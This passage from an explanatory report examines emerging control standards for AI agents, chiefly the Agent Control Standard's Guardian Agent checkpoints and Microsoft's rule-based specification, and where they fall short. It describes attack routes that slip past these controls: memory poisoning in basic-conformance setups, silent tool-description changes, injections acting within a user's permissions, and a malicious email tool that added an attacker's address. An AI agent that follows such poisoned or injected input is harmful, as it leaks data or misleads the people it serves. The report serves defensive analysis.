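The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt at this. A group of contributors released version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, according to Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, whose employer, Pillar Security, is one of them. OWASP announced in September that the standard had become part of its generative AI project. It works like this:

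1. The agent's software pauses at a defined point, for instance just before a tool call, and describes the planned action.
2. A separate program called a Guardian Agent compares the action with the organisation's rules.
3. The Guardian replies with one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer.
4. The agent's software applies the decision, and the exchange becomes part of an audit trail.

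The draft *Agent Control Standard* defines 16 of these points, but a basic implementation needs only six, and writing to memory isn't one of them. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise basic conformance for an agent whose Guardian never checks what goes into its memory, which is where memory poisoning happens.

An optional part of the standard requires the agent's software to notify the Guardian when someone adds, removes or updates a tool during a session. This could expose some rug pulls, but perhaps not those in which the attacker changes a tool's description but not its version number.

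ACS specifies how the agent's software and the Guardian communicate, but it does not supply the rules. Fogel says each security vendor decides how to implement its own controls. Enforcement depends on the company that runs the agent and on which Guardian it chooses. The agent's software declares which optional parts it supports, and the Guardian can reject an agent that lacks a part its rules require.

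Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a separate project with the same initials, gives the example of a rule that bars an email agent from writing to anyone outside the company. The software checks the recipient before the agent sends each message and blocks external addresses. The same rule file works for agents written in different programming languages.

Rules in this form can change much faster than a document. A security team could block a newly discovered malicious tool across all its agents in an afternoon, without waiting for OWASP or NIST to publish guidance. But someone still has to learn about the tool and write the rule. Putting a list of forbidden phrases in a machine-readable file also doesn't make the list stronger, and the proofs about finite guardrails still apply to it. The rule about external recipients is better because it rarely needs updating.

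These standards are new. An undated roadmap for the *Agent Control Standard* puts the changes that would let MCP itself support "deny" and "modify" in the third major version. Microsoft's example uses a beta version, with eight checkpoints and a different set of decisions. A company that buys products built on both may have to write its rules twice.

### Errors, secrecy and harm within the rules

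Faster reports are more likely to contain mistakes. Participants at the CVE program's forum already complained of duplicates and false alarms, and the Frontier Model Forum warns in its presentation against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Incidents are also more likely to be misclassified. OWASP filed the Mexican breach under Excessive Agency and Tool Misuse, although the attackers seem to have used AI tools for their own purposes rather than hijacking someone else's agent.

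The EU's staged deadlines are sensible. The first warning can be short, and TechTarget reports that the Commission expects manufacturers to update it as they investigate. The CVE pilot for AI companies instead requires reproducible evidence before publication. Catalogues could combine the two approaches by publishing provisional entries quickly and labelling them clearly, much as MITRE does with its maturity levels.

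Detailed reports can also help attackers. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from an independent guide to the Act, warns that the EU platform will be an attractive target because it will hold a constantly updated record of dangerous flaws, many without a fix. In exceptional circumstances, national teams can delay passing on a report. That reduces the risk of a leak, but companies in other countries may keep using a vulnerable product without knowing. For most flaws, authorities could tell customers which product is affected and how to limit the damage, but keep the attack method private until there is a fix.

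Design rules have a different weakness, because an attack can do harm without breaking them. Kodathala acknowledges that an injection acting with the user's authority is limited only by what that user may do, and that several permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely post meeting summaries to Slack until it reads a confidential document, after which the same permission becomes dangerous. Microsoft's specification lets a rule account for what the agent has already read, which ordinary access control doesn't do. This helps prevent leaks, but it wouldn't keep a false bank account number out of a summary.

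The malicious email tool would probably have got past a strict rule about recipients, because its own code added the attacker's address. A Guardian that checked the agent's request would have detected nothing wrong. The company needed to check the update before installing it, or to hear quickly that someone else had found the problem.
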